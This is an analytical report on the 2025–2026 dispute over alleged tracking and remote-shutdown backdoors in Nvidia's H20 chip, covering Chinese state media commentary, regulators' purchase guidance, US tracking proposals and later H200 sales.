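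The evidence that American politicians wanted tracking is even stronger, because they put it in writing. Besides the bill, the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan recommended exploring "new and existing location verification features" to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. The word "existing" could understandably worry a Chinese buyer, although the plan did not mention the H20 or remote shutdown.

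No comparable evidence shows that the H20 contained a backdoor. The CAC relied on unnamed experts and a proposal that was not law, and the Global Times relied on people explaining what an attacker could do. The American proposals may even be slight evidence against the charge. Huizenga (2026), a draft amendment to the defence bill, would have the Commerce Department begin by assessing which "potential chip security mechanisms" could reveal smuggling. That would be odd if the government already had a working tracker in Nvidia's chips, though the drafters might not know about a secret intelligence programme.

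An inspection could prove the charge more easily than disprove it. The simplest test is to run H20 servers on an isolated network and record everything they try to send. An unexplained attempt to contact an outside address would be strong evidence of a hidden function, but finding no such attempt would prove little, because the function might activate only on a certain date or command. Inspectors could also ask Nvidia for the source code of its drivers and firmware. They would then have to confirm that this code produces exactly the files that customers install, and repeat the work after each update.

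Hidden circuits are harder to find. A laboratory can grind a chip down layer by layer, photograph each layer and compare the images with the manufacturer's design. But the H20 has tens of billions of transistors, and the process destroys the sample without proving that the next chip is identical. Liu said in the article that effective verification was difficult in the short term because the chip's design and key software were secret. That is a good reason for the CAC to demand documents from Nvidia, and also a reason to doubt that anyone outside the company could have established by 12 August that the H20 had a backdoor.

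### Shipment trackers and Nvidia's location software

Two days after the article appeared, *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (Nusca, 2025) summarised a Reuters report that seemed to support Chinese suspicions. US authorities had secretly placed tracking devices in some shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers containing Nvidia and AMD chips. They did this only in shipments under investigation, to build cases against smugglers. Some of the devices were as large as a smartphone, and Reuters' sources said agents typically hid them in the packaging.

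A location tracker can show where a box went, but it cannot access the chip or switch it off. American investigators have tracked other goods this way for decades. The report shows that they were willing to track AI hardware secretly, which gives Chinese buyers a reason to search their deliveries, but it is not evidence that Nvidia had altered its products or even knew about the trackers. Investigators would also have needed the trackers less if the chips had been transmitting their own location.

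Nvidia's later software is more direct evidence on the CAC's claim about mature technology. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their GPUs across several data centres. According to Newsroom America, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) reports that the company said the software had no kill switch. The announcement came only four months after the summons, which suggests that the unnamed experts were largely right about tracking. It does not support their reported claim about remote shutdown, or show that the H20s on sale in July were secretly sending their location to anyone.

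The software was optional at first, which fit Reber's distinction between tools that customers choose and controls that others impose. That distinction has since become less clear. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 it would make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs. The program already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, and its records feed audits by the US Commerce Department. It gives an American agency information about where foreign customers keep their chips, but it is still not a backdoor, since the companies know they are running it.

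## Other state media, official guidance and chip sales since August 2025

Other state outlets published the harshest statements about the H20 in August 2025, though readers could easily attribute them to the Global Times because they fit its reputation. The tabloid's own main pieces that summer were Hao Min's 21 July commentary, which ended by welcoming the renewed sales, and the 12 August article on how backdoors work.

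### Attacks in other state outlets

China Daily criticised the sales before the summons. *Beware of the US "chip card"* (Meng, Xu-Pan and Wang, 2025), published on 18 July, told readers not to mistake the chip's return for a full change in American policy. It cited Lutnick's and Bessent's explanations of the decision as evidence.

Criticism of the chip's security began on 1 August, the day after the summons, with a commentary titled "Nvidia, how can I trust you?" The commentary demanded "convincing security proofs" from Nvidia, according to Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust*. It also warned that a backdoor could stop electric cars on a motorway or make equipment fail during remote surgery, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese State Media Also Pressures Nvidia to Submit Security Evidence*.

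News outlets around the world attributed the commentary to the People's Daily, but the newspaper never printed it. China Media Project, which studies the Chinese press, traced it to the paper's commentary account on the social network WeChat. The writer was Meng Fanzhe, an editor on the commentary pages, who called himself "your Party newspaper commentary guy" in a video version. An official commentary in the printed paper would have expressed the leadership's agreed view and sent Nvidia a much more serious signal. David Bandurski, the project's director, called the post an "attack-dog tactic" and compared it with the party's use of the Global Times, which often attacks while the People's Daily stays calm. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Global Times, promoted the post on Weibo as a "blockbuster".

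China Daily published a news report on 2 August and a comment two days later. In the report, *Zero tolerance for chips with security risks*, Ma (2025) quoted experts who defended the summons as normal international practice. The comment, *US putting its old-generation chips on Chinese table* (China Daily, 2025), called the H20 "customized", if not castrated, for China. It treated the summons as proof that Chinese regulators had seen through an American attempt to hold back Huawei's Ascend chips. As evidence, it quoted Bessent's statement that Nvidia could sell the H20 because China already had an equivalent. Hao had given a similar account of American motives in the Global Times, but the China Daily comment said nothing favourable about the sales and told Nvidia to prove that "both its chips and intentions are clean".

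On 10 August Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, called the H20 "neither environmentally friendly, nor advanced, nor safe". It concluded that the Chinese, as consumers, could choose not to buy the chip. Reuters attributed the remark to Yuyuan Tantian by name.

Yuyuan Tantian's *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025) was mostly about safety. It described the same two ways of disabling a chip as the Global Times did two days later. Both outlets had consulted the security company Qi An Xin, so the Global Times article adds little independent support to the first.

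One of Yuyuan Tantian's own arguments was that a chip could contain a timer that shut it down after 500 hours of use, even in a data centre with no outside connection. But 500 hours is only about three weeks, and many H20s that Chinese companies had bought before the April ban must have run for longer than that, so a real timer would have needed a higher limit. The article also pointed out that Nvidia sold the H20 almost exclusively to China, so a backdoor would cause no "collateral damage" elsewhere. This somewhat weakens the argument that Nvidia would not have dared to include one.

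The article's best evidence came from a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, on "on-chip governance", meaning controls built into chips to enforce rules about their use. According to Yuyuan Tantian, the report said that Nvidia and other leading companies already sold chips with many of the functions such controls would need, although some were not yet active. That does not amount to a working backdoor, but the CAC may have had the report in mind when it cited unnamed American experts.

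Yuyuan Tantian based its claim that the H20 was not advanced on the chip's computing power, which it put at about 20 per cent of the H100's. The datasheets give 15 per cent. The article concluded that the H20 could not train the largest models, but it did not consider the chip's strength in inference.

In mid-August, the state news agency Xinhua applied the phrase "surveillance empire" to Washington, not to the H20. *America turns chip trade into a surveillance game* (Zeng, 2025) was about the Chip Security Act and the trackers that American agents had hidden in server shipments. It quoted Nvidia's security chief with approval and said that China was ready to "resume orderly imports".

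### The H20's energy efficiency

Yuyuan Tantian's environmental charge is the easiest of the three to check because it includes figures. The article said a server GPU made with modern production methods should perform 0.5 trillion operations per second per watt to count as "energy-saving" and 1.0 trillion to count as "advanced". It put the H20 at about 0.37 trillion.

Juejin's *NVIDIA China Strategy 2025*, a post on a Chinese developers' site, lists the H20's computing power as 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and its maximum power draw as 400 watts:

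148 ÷ 400 = 0.37 trillion operations per second per watt

The arithmetic is therefore right, and the H20 misses the lower threshold by about a quarter. It would need to perform 200 trillion operations per second at the same power draw to pass. But the result depends on the kind of number the chip processes. On 8-bit numbers, which many companies use for inference, the H20 performs 296 trillion operations per second, or 0.74 trillion per watt, and would pass. Yuyuan Tantian did not say which kind of number the standard assumes.

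American export rules also caused much of the shortfall. The H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and draws up to 700 watts, or 1.41 trillion per watt, well above the "advanced" level. To make the H20, Nvidia cut the H100's performance by 85 per cent but its power limit by only 43 per cent.

Computing power per watt is also a poor guide to how much electricity a chip uses to generate an AI model's answers, because memory bandwidth usually limits that work. The H20 has 10 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth for each watt of its power limit, compared with 4.8 for the H100. These figures are based on ratings, not measurements of electricity use, but they suggest that the H20 could be more efficient than the H100 at generating answers, which is what most Chinese buyers planned to use it for.

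The government policy that Yuyuan Tantian cited is an action plan that China's planning agency and other departments issued in July 2024. It requires operators of new and expanded data centres to use servers that reach at least the energy-saving level in two named standards, but it does not itself contain the thresholds. The requirement does not cover existing data centres. According to Harici's *Beijing's energy rules threaten Nvidia H20 chip sales in China*, which summarises a Financial Times report of March 2025, some companies were trying to get around the rules by replacing older chips in existing buildings with H20s.

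### Official guidance on purchases

Chinese officials had been discouraging H20 purchases well before the American ban of April 2025. The Financial Times' sources said a regulator had quietly advised Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent against the chip for several months. The advice had little effect at first. Officials did not enforce the efficiency rules strictly, demand stayed high, and Nvidia earned $17.1 billion in China in its 2025 financial year. In response to the threat, the company still sought a meeting with the head of the planning agency and prepared changes to the chip, as Quartz also reported.

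The pressure grew after the United States allowed sales again. On 12 August, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of companies "over the past few weeks" discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government or national security work. Around the same time, Tencent said it had enough chips and did not plan to buy H20s, according to a Chinese trade report listed in ETO's *NVIDIA's H20s under scrutiny* (2025).

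The motive may have been partly political. Tom's Hardware linked instructions to technology companies to halt H20 orders with Chinese leaders' reported anger at Lutnick's "addicted" remark. That account relies on unnamed sources. Officials were already advising against the chip and had reason to continue without the remark, but anger at it could explain why they pressed harder in August than in March.

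In September the CAC told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and cancel their orders. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands. The Financial Times first described the instruction as covering all of Nvidia's AI chips but then removed the word "all", according to a correction in Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025).

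Later guidance went further and excluded foreign AI chips from state data centre projects. It covered the H20, according to a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis. Reuters also reported that Nvidia estimated its share of the Chinese AI chip market at zero, down from 95 per cent in 2022.

### Timing of the commentary

The table sets the articles beside the official steps.

| Date in 2025 | State media | Officials |
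|---|---|---|
| By March | | A regulator quietly discourages H20 purchases |
| 18–21 July | China Daily and the Global Times question American motives | |
| 31 July | | The CAC summons Nvidia |
| 1–4 August | The People's Daily account and China Daily demand proof from Nvidia | |
| 10–12 August | Yuyuan Tantian and the Global Times explain how backdoors could work | Bloomberg reports notices sent over "the past few weeks" |
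| Mid-August | Xinhua attacks American tracking of chips | |
| Mid-September | | The CAC tells companies to drop the RTX Pro 6000D |

The articles in the table that question the H20's safety appeared after the CAC's summons and repeated the regulator's points about American lawmakers and mature technology. The Global Times was slower than most, publishing its article 12 days after the summons and two days after Yuyuan Tantian's. Criticism of American motives appeared before the summons, but months after officials had begun to discourage purchases.

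The August notices are harder to date. "The past few weeks" could mean that officials sent the first ones before 31 July. If so, the press was giving public reasons for a policy already under way. If officials sent them later, the notices and the articles came out at about the same time. In either case, officials were advising companies against the H20 at about the time that Yuyuan Tantian presented the decision as a free choice by consumers.

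The dates cannot show whether anyone told the outlets what to write or whether the articles changed any buyer's mind. Party authorities do direct Chinese newspapers, but editors would have covered a regulator's public accusation against a company as prominent as Nvidia even without an order. A leaked instruction to the press, or a purchase notice that cited one of the articles, would be much better evidence.

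### The H200 decision of December 2025

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 per cent of the revenue going to the US government. The H200 belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H100 and H20 but does not have the H20's reduced performance. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, rated it at almost six times the H20's performance. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained barred from sale to China.

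The Global Times covered the decision in a news report in its Chinese edition on 10 December. Ni Hao, who had reported on the H20's return in July, wrote it with Ding Liang, a special correspondent in the United States. They relied mainly on American media and described the approval as a victory for Nvidia's lobbyists. They also mentioned the summons and the allegation that the H20 had tracking and remote shutdown technology, but not Nvidia's denial.

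Ni again interviewed Xiang Ligang, who attributed the decision to Trump's concern for the stock market. Xiang said Nvidia had built up a large inventory of chips, and that if it failed to sell them, its falling shares could drag down the whole market. He said China would welcome a more open American policy, but that the chips had to be safe, environmentally friendly and suited to the needs of Chinese AI. He also asked for a stable policy that would let companies plan, and said China's real solution was to control its own core technology.

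Xiang had set no such conditions when he spoke to the Global Times in July. The first two conditions matched Yuyuan Tantian's August complaints about safety and the environment. The security dispute had evidently changed what Xiang thought he should require of an American chip, but he still did not call for a boycott.

Other Chinese commentators disagreed about whether to buy the H200, according to ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* Supporters argued that China would fall behind the United States in AI without the best chips available. Opponents replied that China had only recently escaped its dependence on Nvidia and pointed to the H20 as proof that Washington could quickly withdraw access it had granted.

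### H200 deliveries and the halt in November 2026

The US government began reviewing H200 export applications individually in January 2026, but Beijing then held back Chinese buyers. Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, reported on 9 July that Beijing was about to let selected companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, buy limited numbers. Each buyer would have to explain why it could not use a Chinese chip. Analysts thought Beijing wanted to ease a temporary shortage of training chips while domestic manufacturers caught up, which implies that Huawei's chips could not yet make up the shortage.

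The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). The American licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That is a little over half its average quarterly revenue from the country in the 2025 financial year, though the average includes other products. The recovery had ended by 17 November, when Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, told investors that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China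 AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reported that the company also left Chinese data centre sales out of its forecast for the next quarter. The H20 is a Hopper chip, so Kress's statement covers any remaining licensed sales of it.

The US government had announced new rules the day before. They require licences in some cases where data centres abroad rent computing power to Chinese companies, and for certain chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries. The rules could directly affect ByteDance and Tencent, which had to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland, but Kress did not link the halt to them.

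### The Global Times in November 2026

Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), a news report published in the English edition on 23 November, addressed how long China could manage without new deliveries. Chen Jing, vice president of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, said that existing H20 and H200 chips could sustain Chinese companies' current operations for another six to 12 months. Counted from the report's date, that period ends between May and November 2027.

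Chen expected inference to cause fewer problems than training the next generation of large models, because chips from Huawei and Cambricon could already do much of the inference work. Training requires thousands of chips to run together reliably for months, and a company that changes suppliers must also adapt its software. Chen thought Nvidia could also lose out in the long run, since developers who moved their programs to Chinese chips would have less reason to return to CUDA.

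The estimate is one expert's judgement, without published figures for how many chips Chinese companies own or how heavily they use them. The Global Times printed it fifteen months after warning that the H20 might contain a backdoor. The report counted the H20 among the hardware that would get Chinese companies through a shortage, and did not mention backdoors.

Jensen Huang had stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November. The board voted unanimously to reinstate him on 23 November, according to Global Times' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO with immediate effect* (2026). Shortly after midnight in Beijing, the paper published *Jensen Huang's dramatic reinstatement* (2026), an opinion article under its own name. It ended with "We must remain vigilant", a warning about American politicians and media who profit from hostility to China. The article predicted more investigations,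 delayed export licences and congressional hearings, which could make companies restrict themselves even if nobody proved any wrongdoing. It did not say that Nvidia's chips were dangerous.

Foreign reports drew opposite conclusions from the Global Times' coverage. Cole (2026), in *Chinese state media celebrates Jensen Huang's Nvidia return*, emphasised its sympathy for Huang, while The Straits Times' *China warns Nvidia's Jensen Huang comeback doesn't end 'malicious' risks from US* (2026) emphasised its warning. The coverage contained both, and they were compatible because the Global Times had sided with Nvidia against Washington since at least 2023. But the Straits Times headline attributed to China a view from an unsigned article in the tabloid's "Viewpoint" section that was not labelled an editorial.

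The Global Times published a second news report, *US politicians push stricter chip curbs on China amid Jensen Huang's return* (2026), later on 24 November. Chinese analysts told the paper that concerns about national security and corporate governance were excuses for containing China's development.

No report of resumed Hopper shipments has been found as of early December 2026. China's commerce ministry has threatened unspecified countermeasures if Washington goes ahead with its new rules. The trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Bloomberg that Huang's return might affect the timing and tone of Beijing's response, but that the decisive question was whether Washington would change the restrictions themselves.
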